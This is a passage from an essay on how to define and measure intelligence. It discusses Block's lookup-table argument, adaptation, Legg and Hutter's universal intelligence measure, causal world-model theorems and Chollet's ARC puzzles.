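Most of the dispute concerns the third step. One objection is that every intelligent machine would owe its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that if programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, as a child's is. But if the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the table to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until you learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. Halina describes a real case in which chickens played noughts and crosses in American arcades in the 1970s and hardly ever lost.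 A computer program chose each move, and a light told the chicken when to peck a switch.

Block also extends the idea beyond conversation. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of these pictures can arrive in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each one. A robot with this list could behave as intelligently as a person in every situation it met, including surroundings no person had ever seen.

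### How long a conversation the table could handle

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block works through a rough count himself. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

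(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block notes that a branching tree with only one reply to each remark would save a great deal of space. But if the judge types half of the sentences, the tree still has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches.

Descartes had a similar worry about machines in general, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. He called reason a "universal instrument" that works in all kinds of situations, whereas a machine needs a specific arrangement of its parts for each action. He concluded that for all practical purposes no machine could have enough of these arrangements.

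Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition is supposed to hold in every possible case, so one imaginable exception refutes it. This seems right, and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants it. But he argues that a real machine's conversation can still be excellent evidence of intelligence, because a table for any conversation longer than about half a minute is physically impossible.

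Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, makes the calculation. Spoken English carries roughly 5 bits of information per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. In *t* seconds a judge could therefore say any of about 2^(16.7*t*) different things, and the table needs at least one bit of storage for each. A table with *N* bits of storage can last for at most

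*t* = log₂ *N* / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber generously allows one bit for every cube of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, because physicists do not expect to be able to store anything in a smaller space. A table the size of the universe would then hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, enough to cover 37 seconds of conversation. But a signal from the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive, and a table small enough to answer in time would cover only 27 seconds. A table with a radius of a mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds. Each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000, so a bigger universe would hardly help.

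A judge can try only a few of the possible conversations, so the argument also needs a way to infer a general ability from this sample. Shieber (2007) gives one in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, and judges pick *k* of them at random. The chance that it handles at least three-quarters of the sample is at most about e^(−*k*/16), which is 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. The sampling has to be fair, though. If the judge sticks to topics that the programmers prepared for, the transcript will look just as impressive to a later reader but provide very little evidence of general ability.

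Shieber's calculation rules out pure memorisation, but not every unintelligent method. Block suggests combining a smaller table with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's, which might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. Shieber accepts that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed. His revised standard for intelligence requires a system to manage without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already replied to a similar proposal that anyone who makes it concedes his main point, because they are judging a system partly by what goes on inside it.

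McDermott questions whether the table would be unintelligent. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Another program could convert it into a table by working out every reply in advance, without human writers. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, and that anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table with them too. He would look for the intelligence in the whole table, since the simple procedure that searches it is the wrong thing to compare with a person.

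Block could answer that such a table still only echoes thinking that something else did earlier. It is hard to say who is right without a theory of what kind of processing matters, and Block admits that he has none beyond a certain "richness". In both versions, however, whoever or whatever made the table dealt with every situation before the conversation began, so no situation in the test is new to it. The table is a good counterexample to the claim that coping with everything in a test is enough for intelligence, but a weaker one to the claim that adapting is enough, because a defender can say that the table never adapts.

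### Adapting without intelligence

That reply does not apply to natural selection. When a population of bacteria first meets an antibiotic, most of the bacteria may die, while a few with a protective mutation survive and multiply. Soon the population thrives in a new environment that would have killed nearly all of its ancestors, although no programmer foresaw the drug. Yet nothing in the process thinks about antibiotics, and the mutations arise whether or not they will help.

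The immune system does something similar inside a single body. Certain white blood cells carry receptors that the body assembles partly at random, so together they fit an enormous variety of molecules. When a pathogen arrives, the cells whose receptors fit it multiply. Many of their descendants mutate slightly, and those that fit better multiply more. Some of these cells remain in the body for years, so the adaptation lasts.

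Evolution and the immune system are hard to exclude from intelligence on the grounds that they have no goals. If a thermostat's setting is enough to give it a goal, then the immune system surely has the goal of getting rid of invaders. We could exclude the immune system by requiring a system to represent its goals to itself and reason about them, but then the definition of intelligence would depend mostly on representation and reasoning. We could instead accept that evolution and immunity are intelligent to some degree, though this is far from how people ordinarily use the word.

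A more promising way to separate these systems from intelligent ones is to look at how they find out what works. Dennett's scheme, which Halina sets out, distinguishes three kinds of creature that adapt in different ways. The behaviour of Darwinian creatures changes only over generations, through natural selection, as many individuals die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learn during their lives by trying things and experiencing the consequences. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out possible actions in an inner model of the world and discard the worst ones before acting.

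Halina doubts that real animals fall into these classes, because inborn mechanisms and learning work together in nearly all of them. In one experiment, researchers showed newly hatched ducklings pairs of objects that were either the same or different. The ducklings later preferred new pairs with the same relation, so an inborn tendency to follow whatever they first saw had led them to apply an abstract relation to new objects. Not everything that selection built into an animal is therefore rigid. The distinction between the three ways of adapting is still useful, even if no animal relies on only one of them.

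### Intelligence without lasting memory

In 1953 a surgeon, William Scoville, removed parts of both sides of 27-year-old Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The operation left Molaison unable to form most kinds of lasting memory, and he forgot people and conversations within minutes. But when Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957, they reported an above-average IQ of 112. Molaison could still follow a conversation, understand the instructions for an unfamiliar problem and solve it.

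He coped well with a new puzzle but badly with a new home, because the home required him to remember things for much longer. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. He kept it in mind for fifteen minutes by working out sums that connected its digits, but a minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten being given a number. Ten months after his family moved to another house on the same street, he still hadn't learned the new address.

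If intelligence required lasting adaptation, Molaison would have been unintelligent after the operation, or at best much less intelligent. Hardly anyone who knew his test results would accept that. Block makes a similar point about knowledge in response to the objection that his table couldn't discuss the latest news. He replies that a system can be intelligent without knowing about current events, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for 25 years.

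A language model with frozen weights resembles Molaison in some ways, since it can follow a new rule during a conversation but keeps nothing of it afterwards. If Molaison adapted to the puzzle in front of him, it would be arbitrary to say that the model cannot adapt just because its weights stay the same. However, Molaison had spent 27 years learning in the ordinary way, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of lasting memory, but not whether it could develop without it. The model also acquired its abilities through earlier changes to its weights. But Molaison kept some ability to learn. Over three days he got steadily better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. A frozen model can't improve in this way unless another part of the system keeps a record for it.

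The lookup table is a more serious difficulty because it also changes during a conversation, keeping track of everything the judge has typed. If the judge tells it to answer only in questions from now on, it will, because Aunt Bertha would have. So if any useful change in a temporary state counts as adaptation, the table adapts. To exclude it, we have to consider how a system gets from its new state to its next action. The table needs a separate entry for every possible history, whereas Molaison could apply the same understanding of a rule to cases that nobody had prepared him for.

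Shieber's formula gives good reason to think that a language model is not such a table either. A one-terabyte model has about 8 × 10¹² bits of storage, enough to memorise replies to every possible conversation only if the conversations last less than three seconds. It must therefore use a method that needs less storage. That method might be real abstraction or a large collection of partial tricks, and the model could still have memorised the particular puzzle a tester uses. To find out which, a tester should invent the puzzle's rule after the model's training has ended and try it on many cases.

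There seems to be little point in setting a minimum time that a change must last to count as adaptation. It is more informative to report how long the change lasts and how long the task requires it to last. Solving a puzzle may require remembering things for ten minutes, while getting to know a new neighbourhood requires remembering them for months. A test of one is a poor guide to the other, which matters when researchers ask whether AI systems can learn over the course of a long game.

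### The reading that survives

Adaptation does not define intelligence, because populations of bacteria and immune systems adapt without being intelligent. The claim that intelligence requires adaptation is harder to refute. Molaison is a counterexample only if the adaptation has to last. If temporary changes count, he meets the requirement easily, but so does Block's table, and a requirement that a lookup table can meet doesn't exclude much. A defender could require more, such as the ability to handle situations nobody prepared the system for. That claim is more interesting, but its truth again depends on whether a brilliant specialist such as AlphaGo counts as intelligent.

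The claim that adaptation is a hallmark of intelligence is the easiest to defend, since a hallmark can have exceptions. Successful adaptation is strong evidence of intelligence when the situation is new to both the system and its makers, and when there are too many possible situations to prepare for each. Failure is often harder to interpret. A wasp that goes back into her burrow for the fifteenth time may be running a fixed program, or she may need somewhere to turn round.

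## Mathematical accounts of performing well across many environments

A tester can put an animal or a program into only a few new situations, but a mathematical definition of intelligence can, in theory, cover every possible environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions, including Binet's and Pintner's, and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula for scoring any agent, human or machine.

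### Adding up an agent's results

In this framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward at each step, and the agent responds with an action, which it can base on everything that has happened so far. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and start guessing differently.

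The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) after every possible history;
- μ is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1;
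- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit;
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

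Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A fixed agent that suits the simpler environment scores 1 there and 0 in the other. An adaptable agent needs some time to find out where it is, and scores 0.7 and 0.9. Then

fixed agent: 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125

adaptable agent: 1/8 × 0.7 + 1/32 × 0.9 ≈ 0.116

The fixed agent scores higher, even though it is useless in one of the two environments. Adaptation raises an agent's score only to the extent that it increases reward.

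Adaptation usually brings more reward when the sum includes all computable environments, because an agent starts without knowing which one it is in. Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude learner that records which actions led to rewards would score higher. A learner that also remembers its previous move would do better still, since it could succeed in an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

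It is less clear how well a person would score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and that a person might not score far above some learning algorithms. If the environment sends bare symbols and the person answers by pressing buttons, a low score could partly reflect poor representational alignment. The same person might easily handle an equivalent problem presented as a visual scene. Because the formula gives a single number, it does not separate poor representational alignment from a lack of ability.

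Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The obvious way to approximate it is to generate random programs, use each as an environment, and combine the agent's results.

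### How much depends on the weights

An environment's complexity depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Changing the computer changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but in the example with two environments, one bit is enough to reverse the ranking. If a different reference computer can describe the second environment in 4 bits, that environment's weight rises to 1/16. The adaptable agent then scores about 0.144, and the fixed agent still scores 0.125.

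Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference computer can have an arbitrarily large effect on an agent's score. In one possible environment, a particular first move leads to no reward forever, and any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever. A suitable reference computer gives this environment almost all of the weight, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first move. If AIXI, built for a different reference computer, starts with the bad move, it scores close to zero. They also show that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of reference computer gives it a score extremely close to the maximum.

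These reference computers are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple ones would make little difference to very capable agents. They may well be right, but their claim depends on a way to say which computers are simple or natural, and Leike and Hutter report that no attempt to find one has succeeded. Requiring a short translation from the chosen computer to a standard one only raises the question of which standard to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

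Leike and Hutter also prove that memorisation can score almost as well as any other method. Their version of the formula discounts later rewards, so an agent can store the right action for every history up to some length and then do anything after that. If each reward counts for 5 percent less than the one before, rewards after the first 90 steps carry less than 1 percent of the total weight. With two possible observations per step, a table covering those 90 steps would need about 10²⁷ entries. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They reply to Block's lookup-table machine that they don't care how an agent works as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

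### Level or slope

In a 1995 formulation that Legg and Hutter quote, the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang contrasts adaptive systems with instinctive ones, whose design fixes how they solve each problem. An adaptive system may solve the same problem differently a month later because of what has happened to it in the meantime. On this view, intelligence is closer to the rate at which a system's problem-solving ability changes than to the level of that ability at any given time.

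For example, suppose one program solves 90 percent of the problems in a set every week for ten weeks, while another improves from 20 percent to 60 percent over the same period. The first has a slope of zero, and the second gains four points a week. Wang would call the second more intelligent, although the first would be more useful to someone who needed the problems solved.

Wang also explains why people confuse the two quantities. Human babies start with much the same abilities, so a child who can do more at ten must have learned faster. The original IQ score was the ratio of mental age to actual age, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as a typical twelve-year-old. Computers don't start out equal because programmers can build abilities into them, as Chollet noted about chess.

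Wang's definition correctly excludes drug-resistant bacteria, one of the earlier counterexamples. For Wang, intelligence changes an individual in response to its own experience, whereas evolution changes a species in ways that don't depend on experience. The immune system is harder to classify because it changes within an individual, but partly by random mutation.

Legg and Hutter object to including limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that mentioning limits is superfluous if they are unavoidable, and that if they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that an immensely capable machine was intelligent because it had all the computing power it needed. Nor would we call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. AIXI, for example, has the highest possible universal intelligence but doesn't fit Wang's definition, because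 it never has to manage with insufficient resources.

They agree more about learning. Legg and Hutter write that solving a hard problem immediately may only show experience, and that solving it after unlimited time may only show persistent trial and error. They compare an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in each round. The length of a test can change which agent looks better. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900.

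Slope can also mislead, because someone who has mastered a game has nothing left to learn and so has a slope of zero, while a mediocre beginner may be improving quickly. Testers can avoid this by measuring how fast a system learns tasks that are new to it. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues object that most tests of AI take a single measurement and so miss adaptation. They would measure how much training a system needs to reach a given standard, how much it retains, how much earlier knowledge speeds up later learning, and how much new learning disrupts old. For an overall rate of learning, they suggest a weighted average across tasks, corrected for each task's size and complexity, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

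### Is there a single scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept something close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no way to sort and weight them that isn't arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

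They also point out that few environments suit human beings, and that nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. They suggest that calling a chess program unintelligent because it can't drive is a little like a dolphin blaming us for performing poorly underwater. So they don't think one absurd mistake, such as labelling a picture of a strawberry as a toy poodle, shows that a system lacks general intelligence, just as nobody concludes this about people who fall for optical illusions. This seems right for isolated errors, but a long run of failures on related tasks would still be good evidence about the ability those tasks share, provided the system could read them.

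Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe how a defender of a universal measure might reply. The desert ant gets home by tracking direction and distance, and a hiker in a forest uses landmarks. Realists about intelligence say that both use different means to solve the same abstract problem of planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that an observer invented this common problem and imposed it on the ant. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If each system may be judged only in its own setting, every species that survives counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

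Even if the realists are right about the common problem, that doesn't answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Ants and hikers may both plan paths, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give deserts compared with forests, and finding a path compared with holding a conversation.

Within a limited set of environments, we can sometimes rank agents without weights by placing one above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Another theorem of Leike and Hutter shows that no agent outranks another in this way when all computable environments count. If two agents ever act differently in a way that could matter, some computable environment rewards one of them for its choice and gives the other nothing. A ranking within a limited set is good enough for most purposes, as long as whoever reports it also names the set and explains why that set matters.

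### Agents as systems that would change their policy

A score measures how well a system did but doesn't show why it acted as it did. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as effectively as a valve. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use adaptation to distinguish such accidents from goal-directed behaviour. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is one, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

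Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Now the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, so the two numbers change places. A mouse that goes for the cheese will start to go left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will not. Before the change, the two behaved identically. The definition is therefore about what a system would do in other circumstances, and experimenters have to change the circumstances to find out.

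The thermostat fails this test because its rule stays the same when a cooler replaces the heater. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They likewise count a training process that rewards a program for reaching goals as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't one.

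A language model whose weights are frozen is a harder case. If a user tells it that the left and right buttons have changed places, it may start pressing the other one. We could say that the message changed the model's policy, or that the model always had one large policy, which covers messages about buttons, and the message was just another input. The weights stay the same either way, so the answer depends on what we count as part of the policy and what we count as input.

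The definition also requires that the system be aware of the change. An experimenter can tell a person that the cheese has moved, but a mouse has to find out over repeated trials. A mouse that keeps turning right on the first day may not know yet. Experimenters who want to show that something is not an agent therefore have to make sure it received information about the change in a form it could use.

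### What low regret requires

Kenton and colleagues identify agents by their behaviour, without requiring a particular internal mechanism. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

A causal model shows which variables directly affect which others, and gives the probability of each variable's values given its causes. It can be used to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, which past records alone often don't allow. A barometer's needle usually drops before a storm, so a low reading is good evidence that one is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. A table of readings and storms would fit equally well with the needle causing the weather.

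In the theorem, an agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its *regret* is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The changes are interventions on single variables, such as fixing a value, shifting it by a constant or swapping yes and no, together with random mixtures of these. Richens and Everitt make four main assumptions:

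- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. Forecasting a storm qualifies, and steering a ship through one does not.
- No single policy is best whatever the environment's probabilities are.
- The agent has low regret under every one of these changes, including changes to variables it can't observe.
- The agent knows which change has taken place.

An observer who knows the agent's policy for every change, and how payoffs work, can then reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model is exact if regret is zero. If regret is small, errors in its probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. The exceptions include environments where a variable affects only the spread of payoffs and never their average, but they require such finely balanced numbers that an environment picked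 at random has zero probability of being one.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a forecasting program wins 1 for a correct bet on whether there will be a storm, and nothing for a wrong one. Storms come on 30 percent of days. We tell the program that someone has fixed the barometer at "low", and that a machine will create a storm with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of a storm is now

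*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.3,

which reaches one half when *q* is 2/7, or about 0.29. A perfect program switches its bet there. An observer who knows nothing about the local weather can raise *q* until the bet changes, solve *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* = 1/2 for *p*, and learn that storms come 30 percent of the time when someone holds the needle at "low". If fixing the needle really did make storms likely, a perfect program would bet on a storm even with *q* at zero. The switching point therefore gives both a probability and information about what causes what.

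The observer's estimate is less precise when the program is imperfect. With a regret of 0.05, the program may switch anywhere between about *q* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.32, so the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.26 to 0.33. Richens and Everitt repeat such queries with many mixtures of interventions until the switching points determine the whole model. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, comparing the recovered models with the true ones at different levels of regret.

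They also prove the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out a low-regret policy for any of these changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain drug. To judge the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the drug affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

### Many goals in one environment

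The first assumption excludes most games and nearly all control problems, including the thermostat's, since switching on a boiler changes the temperature. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem for agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. This theorem varies the agent's goal instead of its environment.

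This theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the rules stay the same, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent can be given goals that may take many steps and achieves them nearly as often as the best possible agent would. One can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The estimates improve as the agent gets more reliable and as the goals it can handle get longer.

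An observer can estimate a probability by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 70 percent of the time, and the agent may aim either for "at most *r* openings in ten pulls" or for "more than *r*". When *r* is 6, the second goal succeeds about 65 percent of the time, so a good agent chooses it. When *r* is 7, the first succeeds about 62 percent of the time, so the agent switches to that one. The observer can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the gate opens on roughly seven pulls in ten, and a hundred pulls would give a finer estimate.

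This argument requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning these probabilities. To open the gate on the next pull, the agent needs to know which of two levers works more often, but not how often either works. Success on many short tasks is therefore weaker evidence that an agent has a model of its environment than success on a few long ones.

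### What the theorems leave open

Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent what has changed makes the task easier, so any knowledge it needs when it is told, it also needs when it has to find out for itself. This defends the conclusion that robust agents have causal models. But an agent with such a model can still fail if it doesn't know what has changed, or is told in a form it can't use. If the forecasting program keeps relying on a barometer that someone has secretly jammed, its model of the weather may still be good. The theorem therefore lets us infer a model from success across all the changes, but not the lack of one from a single failure.

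No real test covers all the changes. An agent that copes with a few of them probably has some causal knowledge, as Richens and Everitt say, but the theorem doesn't determine how much. The theorem also doesn't cover some kinds of novelty. Swapping yes and no on an instrument is the right type of intervention, but replacing the whole set of variables is not, as when a forecaster used to reading dials suddenly receives the same information as musical notes.

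It is also unclear what it means for a system to "contain" the model. Richens and Everitt claim that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can work out the same answers from it as from the model. A table of distances between every pair of towns is equivalent to a map in this sense, since a geometer could use it to draw the map, except for its orientation and whether it is mirrored. But a clerk can read distances off the table without ever having thought about a map. Similarly, a version of Block's machine that stored the right decision for every change would satisfy the theorem without understanding any causal relation.

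Such a table is again unlikely because of its size. If someone can leave each of ten yes-or-no variables alone, set it to yes, set it to no or swap its value, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, without counting random mixtures of them. A causal model in which each variable has at most two direct causes needs no more than 40 probabilities to cover them all. A small system that handles every combination must use some of the same structure, though perhaps in pieces that don't resemble a causal diagram.

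Researchers can test whether a system uses an internal model by changing the model and checking whether the system's behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello and found that it had developed an internal record of the board. When they altered that record, the network's predictions changed to match the new board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

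## ARC grid puzzles and intelligence as efficient skill acquisition

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on its results, however it achieves them. Chollet objects that we can't judge a system's intelligence from its skill at a task unless we also know what its designers built into it and how much it practised. In a 2019 paper, he proposes a formula that takes both into account and introduces the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, as a practical test. AI systems struggled with the puzzles for about five years, but by late 2026 the best ones solved nearly all of them.

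### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers can "buy" any amount of skill at a task they know in advance. They can build in knowledge, as the programmers of a traditional chess engine do, or they can use training data. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

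A system can acquire skill in this way with very little ability to generalise. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation from its training along with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. This is Block's lookup table with some tolerance for small differences. A video game can supply unlimited practice data, so the program could become as skilled at the game as its developers liked. More data makes a close match more likely, but it doesn't make the program better at handling situations unlike any it has stored.

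Chollet therefore locates intelligence in the process that produces skills. He distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns about a task, from the "skill program" it produces to perform the task. With a traditional chess program, the programmers are the intelligent system. A language model with frozen weights can also be an intelligent system if it reads an unfamiliar puzzle and writes code that solves it, in which case the code is the skill program.

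### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and how hard it is to generalise. When each task has a pass mark, the formula is

I = Avg [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ Pr(*C*) · GD / (P + E) ]

where

- Avg is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range;
- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value someone places on solving it;
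- *C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum Σ covers only the curricula after which the system can solve the task;
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training;
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a proportion of the solution;
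- GD is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing if you have both the untrained system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

The solution here is the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and its length in bits is the unit for P, E and GD.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line that a program has to label true or false. In training, it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits both points is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false. This rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one, but that program is longer. Chollet argues that a system may need to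 keep information that was useless in the past to be ready for an uncertain future, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights favour simplicity.

To see how the formula works, suppose that two learners always manage to learn a task whose solution is 100 bits long, and let *ω* · *θ* be 1. Both start with 20 bits of the solution, so P is 0.2, and GD is 0.5 for both. The fast learner absorbs what the training offers straight away, and its experience comes to 30 bits. The slow learner needs to meet the same information several times. Chollet's method counts it again each time, until the learner has absorbed it, which here brings the total to 80 bits. Then

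fast learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1

slow learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

Suppose that a third system's developers knew about the task and built in 90 bits of the solution. Training supplies 5 more, which leaves 5. The system scores 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05, although it performs the task as well as the others.

Relevant knowledge therefore lowers a learner's score. If two students learn a surgical technique equally quickly, the one who already knew more anatomy counts as less intelligent. A measure of learning ability should work this way, because the other student did as well with less knowledge to draw on.

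Someone still has to choose the tasks in the formula and their values. Chollet accepts this and rejects a universal scale, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists ask for the longest route, people do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Chollet proposes to judge machines on tasks that matter to people, and to say so openly. This avoids weighing every possible environment, but we can't learn much from it about the intelligence of a system with very different concerns.

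### How the puzzles work

An ARC puzzle shows a few examples, usually about three, of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The test-taker then gets a new input and has to construct the output, including its height and width. In one of Chollet's puzzles, the task is to complete a symmetrical pattern. Each cell has one of ten colours, and a grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the contests now allow two.

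Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind. Every input shows three shapes on a black background, and every output is a small grid containing one of them. In the first example, the output contains a blue plus sign of five cells and leaves out a red shape of three cells and a green one of four. The rule might be to copy the blue shape, the most symmetrical shape or the largest shape. In the second, the output contains a red rectangle of six cells, although the input also has a blue shape, so the rule is not about blue. In the third, the output contains a lopsided yellow shape of eight cells, although the input also has a small square, which rules out symmetry and leaves "copy the largest shape". The output grid is also always just big enough to hold the shape.

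The largest shape in the test input is a green rectangle of two rows and four columns, with one corner cell missing. The answer is therefore a grid of the same size, with seven green cells and a black one in the missing corner.

Solving this puzzle requires the idea of an object (touching cells of the same colour belong together), the ability to compare small numbers, and a little geometry. Developmental psychologists call such basic knowledge *core knowledge*. It also includes the expectations that objects hold together and don't suddenly vanish, and that some things are agents with goals. Children usually acquire it before they are four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Chollet designed the puzzles to require no other knowledge, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats or dogs. He concedes that psychologists haven't settled exactly what core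 knowledge includes. He also warns that a system may score low because it lacks core knowledge rather than because it learns slowly.

Each puzzle has its own rule, and many are secret. The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 400 training puzzles, 400 public test puzzles and 200 private ones. The secrecy is meant to make the puzzles new to the developers as well as to their systems. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests on the puzzles, states the principle as "the test taker must not know what the test will be".

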